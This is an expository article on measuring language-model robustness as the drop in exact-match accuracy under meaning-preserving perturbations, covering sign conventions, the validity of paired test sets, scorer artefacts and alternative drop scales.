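# Measuring Robustness by the Drop in Exact-Match Accuracy: Definition, Sign and Blind Spots

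## What the measure is and what it is meant to show

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers usually evaluate one by giving it a fixed list of questions and counting the correct answers, but that count applies only to the questions as worded. Users will misspell words, rephrase questions, or paste in irrelevant material, and researchers call a model robust if it still answers correctly despite such changes. A common way to measure robustness is to score the model on the original questions and on an altered version of them, then subtract one score from the other.

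A model's score on unaltered tasks is a poor guide to how far that score will drop when the tasks are disturbed. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), a test of language models working as agents, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unaltered tasks of one benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much when the researchers disturbed the tasks.

### Exact match

Exact match (EM) scores a model's answer 1 if, after a fixed clean-up step, it is the same string as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is which Paris landmark opened in 1889, and the reference answer is "Eiffel Tower". The reply "the Eiffel tower." scores 1 because the clean-up removes differences in capitals, articles and punctuation, but "Eiffel Tower, in Paris" scores 0 even though it is also correct.

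The exact-match rule comes from *SQuAD* (2016), in which Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. They counted a prediction as correct if it exactly matched any reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Their description does not mention capitals, but the official scoring script ignores those too. It converts the predicted and reference answers to lower case, removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces, and then tests whether the two are equal. Hugging Face's *compute score* is a copy of this script. A question with no prediction scores 0.

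Exact match is a very literal rule, and people do badly on it. Human answers scored 77.0% on the *SQuAD* test set, and the mismatches came mostly from inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough") and seldom from disagreement about the answer. In *Quasar* (2017), which uses the same rule, human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". *Quasar* suggests that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful. Measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy relies on a similar assumption. If a model loses three points to strict matching on both the original and the altered test, subtracting one score from the other cancels the loss. This works only if the alteration doesn't change the form of the model's answers.

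### The subtraction

The original test questions are the clean set. The same questions after a defined alteration, such as typos or a paraphrase, are the perturbed set. To bear on robustness the alteration should be meaning-preserving, which is to say that it leaves the correct answer, and the information needed to reach it, unchanged. Degradation, or D, is then

D = EM(clean) − EM(perturbed)

in percentage points. Here is a ten-question test, with 1 for a match and 0 for a miss:

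| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | EM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Perturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

D is 80 − 60 = +20 points. It is the net result of three losses (questions 2, 6 and 10 went from right to wrong) and one gain (question 4 went from wrong to right). Some researchers divide D by the clean score, which here gives a relative drop of 25%.

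D can be calculated whether or not the alteration preserved the meaning. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) applies the same subtraction to exact-match scores for systems that look up documents before answering. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.6% with clean documents and 27% with documents containing factual errors, a D of about 72 points. The same model scored 42.3% with no documents. The errors replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, so a model that reads its documents faithfully will answer incorrectly. D is a good measure here of how far a model follows a bad source, but it does not measure how well the model copes with a typo. The value of D alone does not show which of the two was measured.

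### Where the method came from

Jia and Liang (2017) used an early version of the measure in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added one misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. To write it, they replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, invented a fake answer of the right type, combined the altered question and fake answer into a statement, and had crowdworkers fix the grammar. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model's answer changed from John Elway to Jeff Dean. The average F1 score across sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, so this 39-point drop is related to D but not directly comparable with exact-match figures.

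Jia and Liang also gave the test to people, whose score dropped from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop came from the procedure. For each question, the harshest version of the test used whichever of up to five added sentences produced the worst answer, and if five groups of people answer the same question, one group will probably get it wrong. With a single sentence picked at random, the human score dropped by 3.4 points. Part of a positive difference can therefore come from how the researcher selects the perturbed questions.

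They also drew a contrast with work on images. An image classifier is oversensitive if invisible noise changes its label. A reading system that mistakes a sentence about Jeff Dean for one about John Elway is "overstable" because it misses a change that matters. D is positive for both faults, even though they are nearly opposite.

Two years later Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied fifteen kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths to a standard set of test pictures. Unlike an adversary, they did not tailor the damage to the classifier. Their results show that a measure of the fall, such as D, can rank two models in the opposite order from their perturbed scores. AlexNet, a network from 2012, had an error rate of 43.5% on clean pictures, and the later ResNet-50 had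 23.9%. ResNet-50 also had less error on damaged pictures, scoring 76.7 on a scale where AlexNet is 100. Yet its increase in error from clean to damaged pictures was 105.0 on a similar scale, slightly worse than AlexNet's. ResNet-50 was better on damaged pictures mainly because it was better on all pictures.

With language models, researchers began altering the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) list earlier studies that inserted irrelevant text into school mathematics problems, shuffled answer options, introduced typos, or changed only casing and whitespace. Accuracy changed each time. Their own study comes close to the pure form of the measure. They ran 23 models on the original and reworded versions of several tests, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which exact match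 means choosing the right option. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.64. But in one question about Abraham Maslow, the option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", so some of the 7.72-point drop may come from poor rewording rather than from the models.

*perturber* (2026) presents a service with a catalogue of 68 named perturbations. It argues that each study has been writing its own perturbations, with small differences that make results hard to compare between studies. It also cites a finding by Romanou and colleagues that a single perturbation reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases.

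### Staying correct and staying the same

Hendrycks and Dietterich separated two properties that both go by the name of robustness. Let x be an input, y its correct label and f(x) the classifier's output. Then

- corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c;
- perturbation robustness is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), averaged over small perturbations ε.

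The first concerns whether the answer is still correct, while the second concerns whether it is still the same answer and does not involve the correct label y.

Robustness to corruptions and robustness to perturbations do not always improve together. Adding batch normalisation, a standard training technique, to a network called VGG-19 made it more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. VGG networks in general did worse than ResNets on corrupted pictures but were sometimes more stable under perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not think this trade-off was necessary, since other methods improved both kinds of robustness.

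D addresses only the first property. EM(perturbed) is the first formula applied to questions instead of pictures, and D is how far it falls below the clean score. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of France, first without a typo and then with one. It is consistent if it answers "Lyon" both times and inconsistent if it answers "Lyon" and then "Marseille". Neither case adds to D, because all of these answers are wrong.

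The size of D can never exceed the share of questions on which the answer changed, because only a changed answer can turn a match into a miss or a miss into a match. If no answer changed, D is zero. But D can also be zero when answers did change, because losses and gains can cancel. In the ten-question test above, at least four answers (40%) changed, but D is 20 points because of this cancellation.

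*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tests models that find the right button on a screenshot. It reports the difference in accuracy, which it calls robustness, and the share of items that changed from hit to miss or miss to hit, which it calls consistency. Consistency counts the losses and gains that cancel out in the accuracy difference. But it still depends on the reference answer, so it would miss a change from one wrong answer to another, such as Lyon to Marseille, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition would count.

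### Which way the sign runs

Researchers do not agree on which score to subtract from which. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as perturbed accuracy minus clean accuracy and notes that it is therefore usually negative. Kostić and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues report a drop as a positive number. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, uses the same convention and explains that its "negative drops" are improvements.

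Some papers still report a drop as a negative number. *NumPert* (2025), which tests models on checking numerical claims, marks a drop with a minus sign, and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, reports changes in success rate of −45.33 to −34.32 points. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) uses both signs. It defines degradation as the difference between clean and perturbed performance, then gives the same fall in F1 as −0.095 in a table and as a drop of 0.095 in the text.

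From here on, D is the clean score minus the perturbed score, so a positive D means that the model did worse on the perturbed set. Converting a figure calculated as perturbed minus clean means reversing its sign and, if the scores are fractions, multiplying by 100. For example, a change of −0.095 in F1 becomes a drop of 9.5 points, still in F1 rather than exact match.

Switching between the two conventions also reverses rankings and the signs of correlations. A higher value is better on Zhang and colleagues' scale but worse on the scale of D. They found a negative correlation between how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation and its robustness to it, which would be positive if computed with D. If a paper doesn't state its convention, it is safest to find a row that gives both accuracies and do the subtraction by hand.

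### The plain reading

Most people would take a positive D to mean that the model is fragile and a D of zero to mean that it is robust. By the same logic, a negative D would mean that the model is better than robust, since it did better on the altered questions than on the originals.

Yang and colleagues state that a difference near zero indicates an unaffected model and a large one indicates severe degradation. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, tabulates an "EM drop" for each kind of perturbation as one measure of robustness. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses the drop to label a model's success on individual problems. It takes problems that the model always solves in their original form and rewrites them in several ways. The model counts as robust on a problem if the largest drop in accuracy across the rewrites is at most 0.10, and its success counts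 as spurious if that drop is 0.25 or more. Because every labelled case starts from perfect accuracy, its drop cannot be negative.

Taking a smaller drop in accuracy (D) to mean greater robustness can give odd results. When Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from its clean score of 86.1%. The very small gemma-3-270m-it had a D of −0.3, the lowest of the 23 models, which would make it the most robust. But its clean score was only 13.3%, and random guessing among four options would give about 25%.

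## Building the paired test sets and fixing the scoring rule

D compares two runs of the same model, so anything that differs between the runs besides the alteration ends up in the number. Preparing the measurement is mostly a matter of removing such differences:

1. Choose alterations that the model's users are likely to produce.
2. Make one altered copy of each question and keep it linked to the original.
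3. Check that the correct answer survives in every copy, and remove each failed pair from both sets.
4. Fix the prompt, the model's settings and the scoring rule before looking at any results.
5. Run an unaltered copy of the clean set through the same process.

The unaltered copy should give a D close to zero. A large value means the process itself is changing something, for instance by adding a line break or cutting off long questions. The copy's D also helps estimate chance variation.

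### Choosing the alterations

*Brittlebench* sorts its alterations into four groups: changes to words (typos, split or merged words, stray spaces), additions to the prompt such as a persona or an emotional plea, padding at the start and end, and paraphrases. The *perturber* catalogue also covers look-alike characters, page layout, date formats and the order of fields in structured data. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) based the changes in *FLUKE* on linguistics, ranging from spelling through grammar and negation to dialect. They found that models performed worse under fluent changes, such as a new sentence structure or a casual style, than under corruptions such as swapped letters, and that the most damaging change depended on the task. A robustness test made only of typos could therefore miss the most damaging changes.

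*perturber* marks an alteration as in scope if it preserves meaning and a real user could produce it. Eight alterations fail this test, including some that hide instructions in invisible characters. The strength of an alteration also matters. The default typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, and one of the typo examples in *perturber* is "hWahc is a chemical change?". Few users type like that, so a D measured at such a setting is weak evidence about ordinary use, and the strength belongs in the report next to the result.

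A realistic alteration can also be invalid. *GLARE* (2026) tests a model that turns plain-English questions into database queries. Dropping words from the questions is realistic, because users do send clipped requests such as "top chair classroom". The model scored 42.6% with dropped words and 79.6% with spelling errors. Part of that gap reflects missing information rather than fragility, because dropping a content word can remove something the model needs to write the query.

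Some alterations are meant to change the answer. Adding "not" to a film review can turn it from positive to negative, and Otmakhova and colleagues then update the reference answer. Such items are useful for testing whether a model's answer changes when it should, but they don't belong in a D meant to measure the effect of harmless changes.

It also matters which part of the test item changes. In its examples from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, *perturber* changes only the question, not the options or reference answer. *Brittlebench* keeps typos out of equations. Both precautions prevent damaging changes like the rewording of Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs".

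### Checking that the answer survives

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used one of the more thorough procedures. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, guided by a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as casual or polite. Each paraphrase then had to pass three filters:

- **Overlap.** It shares less than 80% of its words with the original, counted against the shorter of the two. This removes near-copies, which would pull D towards zero.
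- **Model judge.** GPT-4.1-mini confirms that both versions ask for exactly the same information.
- **Entailment.** A smaller model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, finds that each version follows from the other. A paraphrase that drops a condition should fail in one direction, and one that adds a condition should fail in the other.

Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% from SimpleQA, two tests of factual knowledge. They agreed on 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K, two mathematics tests. The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, which is a weakness of the procedure. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30, and the models' answers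 changed about as often as before.

*perturber* pairs its judge with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. This guards against the judge approving pairs merely because they look almost identical. Similarity between embeddings (numerical representations of the two texts) would be a less useful second measure because it tends to track the judge's verdict (a correlation of 0.57, against −0.37 for edit distance). The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated all pairs from the formatting, normalisation and padding families as having the same meaning, and 74% of pairs from the word-level family. The average share rated the same in meaning was 67% for in-scope alterations and 15% for out-of-scope ones.

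These rates come from only six input texts, and they depend on the judge as well as the alterations. The judge gave low scores to look-alike characters, which people can read easily, so a model judge may misread the same changes as the model being tested. It can also be too lenient, as when it passed a pair that turns "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

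*Brittlebench* checks only that each alteration preserves the reference answer and the information needed to reach it, a narrower criterion that suits D well. GPT-5 applied this criterion to 2,400 pairs from the four riskiest alterations (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words) and found five failures, so 99.8% passed. The failures came from changes to small but critical words, such as a split in "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities.

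The human part of that check suggests that 99.8% is optimistic. Three experts labelled 35 pairs for each combination of test and alteration, or 840 in all. They agreed with one another in 89.2% of cases and with GPT-5 in 94.0%. GPT-5 flagged almost no pairs, so nearly all of the 6% disagreement must come from pairs that the experts marked as damaged and GPT-5 passed. By the experts' standard, around 5% of these pairs may have lost something important.

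Otmakhova and colleagues tested most directly whether the answer survived the alteration. For their classification tasks, four annotators per item first checked that the altered text was fluent and contained the intended change. For most kinds of alteration, 70–90% of items passed. Annotators then answered the altered question without seeing the original answer, and the researchers discarded items that received a "Not sure" response. They also discarded texts that had changed more than expected, the reverse of Faghih and colleagues' overlap filter. Such checking is expensive, and they kept only about 100 items per alteration and task.

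### What invalid items do to D

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that the alteration destroys the answer in 30 of them, or 3%. The model is perfectly robust and answers the other 970 equally well in both versions. If it got all 30 right when they were clean and gets all 30 wrong now, D is +3 points with no fragility at all. More generally, if q is the share of invalid items,

D = (1 − q) × D(valid items) + q × D(invalid items)

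and the last term can never exceed q. It is usually smaller. A model that was right on 80% of the invalid items when they were clean can lose only 2.4 points on them, and on a multiple-choice test it will win some of those back by guessing. An invalid item can also lower D, for example if a paraphrase gives the answer away.

These amounts are large compared with many reported drops. An invalid rate of about 2% could by itself produce the 1.64-point drop that Kostić and colleagues found when they rearranged sentences in MMLU. On GSM8K, the thirteen models that Faghih and colleagues tested lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, averaged over all wordings, while human checkers disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of pairs. If those pairs were all invalid paraphrases that the filters missed, they could account for the whole drop. They probably account for much less, since a paraphrase that doesn't ask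 "the exact same thing" can still have the same answer. Even so, a drop smaller than the invalid rate is weak evidence that a model is fragile.

When an altered item fails the check, its original must be removed too. Otherwise the two sets contain different questions, and D partly measures which set is harder. Otmakhova and colleagues therefore score the clean version only on questions that have a surviving altered copy. Researchers should also check validity before seeing the model's answers. If they inspect only the questions that the model got wrong after the alteration and discard the faulty ones, they will remove losses but no gains and make D too small.

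### Fixing the settings and finding the answer

Both runs must use the same model version, output length limit, decoding settings and instructions around the question. Decoding settings control how the model chooses each successive piece of text. Kostić and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in that choice, to 0 and fixed the random seed.

Scoring then involves finding the answer in the model's reply and comparing it with the reference. For multiple-choice questions, *Brittlebench* lets the model reason freely but tells it to put its final letter inside a marked answer field. A program reads only that field, so it finds no answer if the reply omits the field.

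How a researcher scores missing answers can greatly change the measured accuracy. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) includes 717 Spanish claims that an alteration changed from true to false. The untrained base model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of them. Its accuracy was 73.71% on those 175, but 17.99% on all 717 if unreadable replies counted as errors. The share of unreadable replies also varied with the kind of item, from 42.5% on claims that were false before and after the alteration to 75.6% on those that became false.

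Leaving out unreadable replies would break the pairing, because the model's replies would then determine which questions are scored. The official SQuAD rule scores a missing prediction as 0, which keeps every pair. Under this rule, D also includes failures to follow the format, so the share of unreadable replies in each set should appear beside it.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, separated the two stages, finding the answer and matching it to the reference, for 36 models on 15 tasks. They compared rule-based scoring with the verdicts of a large model that agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time. On mathematics, the rules understated Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the program failed to find the answer. On questions about a passage, the rules understated Gemma-3 4B's accuracy by 30.8 points, even though the program found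 virtually every answer. Gemma's answers were often too wordy to match the reference, even under a word-overlap rule more lenient than exact match.

### How exact match creates a false drop

Such errors can cancel out of D, but not if the alteration changes how often they occur. Let A be the true share of right answers, m the share of right answers that the scorer rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

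measured accuracy = w + (1 − w − m) × A

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, uses this relation to analyse how grading errors affect model training. If w and m are the same in both runs, the measured D is the true drop multiplied by (1 − w − m). For example, if a scorer rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 9.

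Now suppose the model is right on 80% of questions in both runs, but the alteration leads it to phrase its answers differently. For example, a casual question may draw a chattier reply, and a passage full of synonyms may lead the model to answer with a synonym. If exact match rejects 5% of the right answers on the clean set and 10% on the perturbed set, the scores are 76% and 72%. D is then +4 points, although the model is right equally often in both runs.

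Tiny differences can trigger a rejection. *TinyV* (2025) describes a mathematics checker that marks "f(x)=2x" wrong because the reference has spaces in it, and another answer wrong because it has "∞" where the reference has "+∞". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers, which are more forgiving than plain exact match, on four sets of mathematics problems. Almost every answer they accepted was right, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of right answers.

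The checker's configuration makes a large difference too. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. To make a result reproducible, researchers therefore have to fix the library's version and settings and publish them along with its name.

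### The same answers under three scorers

Kostić and colleagues show how much the choice of scorer can change the reported drop. They tested each of 23 models, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on MMLU, 1,000 SQuAD questions and 135 open clinical questions, without worked examples in the prompt.

To replace words with synonyms, Kostić and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite each item, keep technical terms, and list its substitutions. On SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged so that an exact match remained possible. To change the syntax, they first used a parser to identify the parts of each sentence, such as subject and object. Fixed rules then determined which transformations were possible, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct carried out the chosen one. For instance, a sentence could go from active to passive only if it had a direct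 object and its main verb was not "have". Kostić and colleagues constrained the rewrites carefully, but they do not report a separate check of the finished items like that of Faghih and colleagues.

They scored the SQuAD answers by exact match, token F1 and semantic answer similarity (SAS), which uses a neural network to estimate how close two answers are in meaning. The table shows one model's results and averages calculated from the figures for all 23 models.

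| Scorer | GPT-4.1-Nano, clean score | GPT-4.1-Nano, drop with synonyms | All models, drop with synonyms | All models, drop with new syntax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 76.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Token F1 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| SAS | 94.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The table doesn't show that 3.2 of GPT-4.1-Nano's 5.3 lost points were artefacts of strict matching and only 2.1 were real, because exact match, F1 and SAS use different scales. If a model changes its answer from the correct "Lyon" to "Marseille", it loses the full mark under exact match and F1, but it may lose much less under SAS, since both are French cities. The smallest model, gemma-3-270m-it, matched the reference on only 20.8% of clean questions but had an SAS of 61.2. SAS can therefore be expected to drop less than exact match even if every lost answer is plainly wrong.

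The order reverses when the drop is measured as growth in GPT-4.1-Nano's shortfall from 100. With synonyms, that shortfall grew by 23% under exact match (from 23.2 to 28.5), 39% under F1 and 36% under SAS. Exact match also does not always give the largest drop in points. With new syntax, Ministral-8B lost 0.6 points under exact match and 1.9 under F1.

The gap shows that the size of D depends on the scorer, so drops measured with different scorers are not comparable. It also suggests that some losses may be only changes of wording. Finding out how many requires regrading the answers as simply right or wrong, for gains as well as losses, since a strict scorer can create both.

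### Long and multi-part answers

The more parts an answer has, the more chances there are for one not to match. If an answer has k parts and each matches independently with probability p, the whole answer matches with probability p^k. The table shows the effect of an alteration that lowers p from 98% to 97%.

| Parts in the answer | EM, clean | EM, perturbed | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
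| 5 | 90.4% | 85.9% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 73.7% | 8.0 |

The same small change in the model's behaviour looks eight times as large on the ten-part test. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which reduces this effect, but D from a test of long answers still can't be compared with D from a test of single-word answers.

Multi-part answers also leave more room for harmless variation, such as a different order or an "and" in place of a comma. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a widely used checker, can misjudge problems with several answers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The checker wrongly rejected lists and free text most often.

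One remedy is to score each part separately and report the average next to the exact-match score. If both fall by a similar amount, whole answers are probably going wrong. If the average barely moves while exact match falls sharply, the losses come from single parts, and reading some of those answers can show whether the content or only the format changed.

### Using a model as the grader

A language model can grade answers by meaning, which avoids many false rejections. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid scoring caused much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier studies. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

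The rigid scorer in that contrast picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, without using a written answer, so it was not exact match. On MATH, where the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the model judge's. Better scoring removes a good part of the apparent fragility, but not all of it. When Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates, the verdict stayed the same for 73% of questions, so the correctness of the answer really did change at least once for the other 27%.

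Model graders also make errors, which can distort D more than strict matching does. In a comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the error rates are the same in both runs, the formula above gives a measured drop of about 9 points with the rule-based checker and about 5 with the model grader when the true drop is 10. Other graders do much better. For example, a small model that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained to grade answers correctly judged 89.3% of answers to SQuAD-v2, a later version of SQuAD, compared with 72.3% for rules.

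A grader's verdict can also depend on the wording of its own instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures this sensitivity and cautions against assuming that a judge can replace string matching without drawbacks. The grader's model version and prompt therefore need to be held constant too. Showing the grader the original question in both runs also helps, because it keeps typos meant for the tested model from affecting the grader.

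It is usually safest to keep exact match as the published rule, since anyone can reproduce it, and to also run a fixed grader over the same answers. Grading a sample from both the clean and the perturbed set by hand shows whether either scorer makes more mistakes on one set than on the other.

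## Computing the drop and combining several perturbations

Once every answer has a score of 1 or 0, computing D takes one subtraction. But D is only one measure of the fall from a clean accuracy C to a perturbed accuracy P, and other measures can rank the same two models differently. Most studies also test several perturbations, so they need a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule can even change the sign of the drop.

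### Five ways to express the same fall

When Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 56.3% and GPT-OSS-120b's fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. Both models lost 9.7 percentage points. The table shows that loss on five scales, with C and P as fractions between 0 and 1.

| Scale | Formula | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-120b | Looks more fragile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
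| Absolute drop (D) | C − P | 9.7 points | 9.7 points | Neither |
| Relative drop | (C − P) / C | 14.7% | 11.3% | Qwen3-4B |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − P) / (1 − C) | 1.29 | 1.70 | GPT-OSS-120b |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(C / (1 − C)) − ln(P / (1 − P)) | 0.41 | 0.65 | GPT-OSS-120b |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √C − 2 arcsin √P | 0.20 | 0.25 | GPT-OSS-120b |

There is a case for each scale:

- **Absolute drop** counts extra wrong answers. Either model gives 97 more of them per 1,000 questions, which is usually what someone deploying it needs to know. D is also easy to take apart, because D for a whole test is the average of D for its parts, weighted by their size.
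- **Relative drop** compares the loss with what the model had to lose. After subtracting gains, Qwen3-4B lost about one in seven of its correct answers and GPT-OSS-120b about one in nine.
- **Ratio of error rates** suits someone who has to find and fix the mistakes. That person's work would grow by 29% with Qwen3-4B and by 70% with GPT-OSS-120b. The ratio is undefined if the clean accuracy is 100%.
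- **Difference in log-odds** starts from the number of right answers per wrong one, which fell from 6.2 to 3.2 for GPT-OSS-120b and from 1.9 to 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. It treats right and wrong answers alike, so computing it from error rates changes only the sign. It is undefined if either accuracy is 0% or 100%.
- **Cohen's h** is a standard statistic for comparing two proportions. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a given difference is easier to detect in a sample, and it is defined everywhere. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Qwen3-4B's value is 0.199 before rounding, so it just misses "small".

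The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size and its D on MMLU, and concluded that larger models were less robust on that test. Three of their Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, lost 7.0, 8.1 and 9.3 points, which fits the conclusion. The models' error rates grew by factors of 1.17, 1.22 and 1.47, which fits it even better. But their relative drops, 12.1%, 12.9% and 11.6%, show no such trend.

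Work on images adds another scale, whose name is confusing. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error takes a classifier's rise in error at each of five strengths of a corruption, adds up the five rises, and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet:

Relative CE = Σ(E − E_clean) / Σ(E_AlexNet − E_clean, AlexNet)

The scale is "relative" because it subtracts each classifier's own clean error, while the plain corruption error does not. Unlike the relative drop, it does not divide by the clean score. Dividing by AlexNet's total adjusts for how harsh each corruption is, so fog does not dominate the average just because it hides more of the picture than a change in brightness. A study of language models could make the same adjustment by dividing each D by the D of a fixed reference model.

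A drop reported with a percent sign may be in percentage points or relative to the clean accuracy. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an accuracy drop as a difference that may be "absolute or percentage" and gives a 20% drop as an example. Starting from 80%, that could mean a fall to 60% or to 64%. The abstract of *Brittlebench* puts the largest fall in performance at about 21%. This figure is in percentage points. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 43.48% to 21.87%, a relative drop of about 50%.

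### Dividing by the clean score

*PromptRobust* (2023), a test of deliberately harmful changes to prompts, introduced the relative drop for language models under the name "performance drop rate". It argued that absolute drops might not be comparable across its 13 datasets, which had different scoring rules and clean scores. *AgentPerturb* argues more specifically that, without dividing by the clean score, a weak model would look robust simply because its score has less room to fall.

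In *AgentPerturb*, perturbations lowered the average score of ten models from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. The drop in points was larger on APEX-Agents (15.3 against 6.6), but the relative drop, which is the measure *AgentPerturb* compares, was larger on Toolathlon (26.4% against 21.8%). The effect is also larger on APEX-Agents when measured by the ratio of error rates or the difference in log-odds.

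Small clean scores also make the relative drop unstable. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2 both scored 7.1 on the perturbed Toolathlon tasks. Their clean scores of 12.0 and 16.0 differed by only one task in 25, but their relative drops were 40.8% and 55.6%. Such models also affect the average relative drop, which is 26.4% when computed as the average loss divided by the average clean score, and 29.9% when computed as the average of the ten models' own relative drops.

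Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, object that the relative drop is asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%. An average of relative drops can therefore have the wrong sign. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 40% on one test and rises from 10% to 20% on another. The relative drops are +50% and −100%, which average to −25%, an apparent improvement, although mean accuracy fell from 45% to 30%.

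They also object that the relative drop is undefined when the clean score is zero. They compute robustness question by question, comparing the score on the original wording (0 or 1) with the share of its variants that the model gets right. If the model gets the original wrong and some variant right, the relative drop requires division by zero. Earlier studies left such questions out, so they counted losses but not gains. This is a strong reason not to compute relative drops per question. It matters much less for one relative drop computed over a whole test, where the clean score is zero only if the model got nothing right.

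Ackerman and colleagues instead propose Cohen's h divided by π, which ranges from −1 to 1. They subtract clean accuracy from perturbed accuracy, so a fall is negative. A fall from 80% to 10% gives −0.5, and a rise from 10% to 80% gives +0.5. A fall from 100% to 80% has a size of 0.295, about twice that of a fall from 80% to 60% (0.141). A model starting at 80% would have to fall to about 36% to match the size of the fall from 100% to 80%.

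They also average the absolute value of h so that gains and losses don't cancel. Granite-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model, had an average h of −0.04 on a test of recognising abusive statements but an average absolute h of 0.18, so its answers were changing in both directions.

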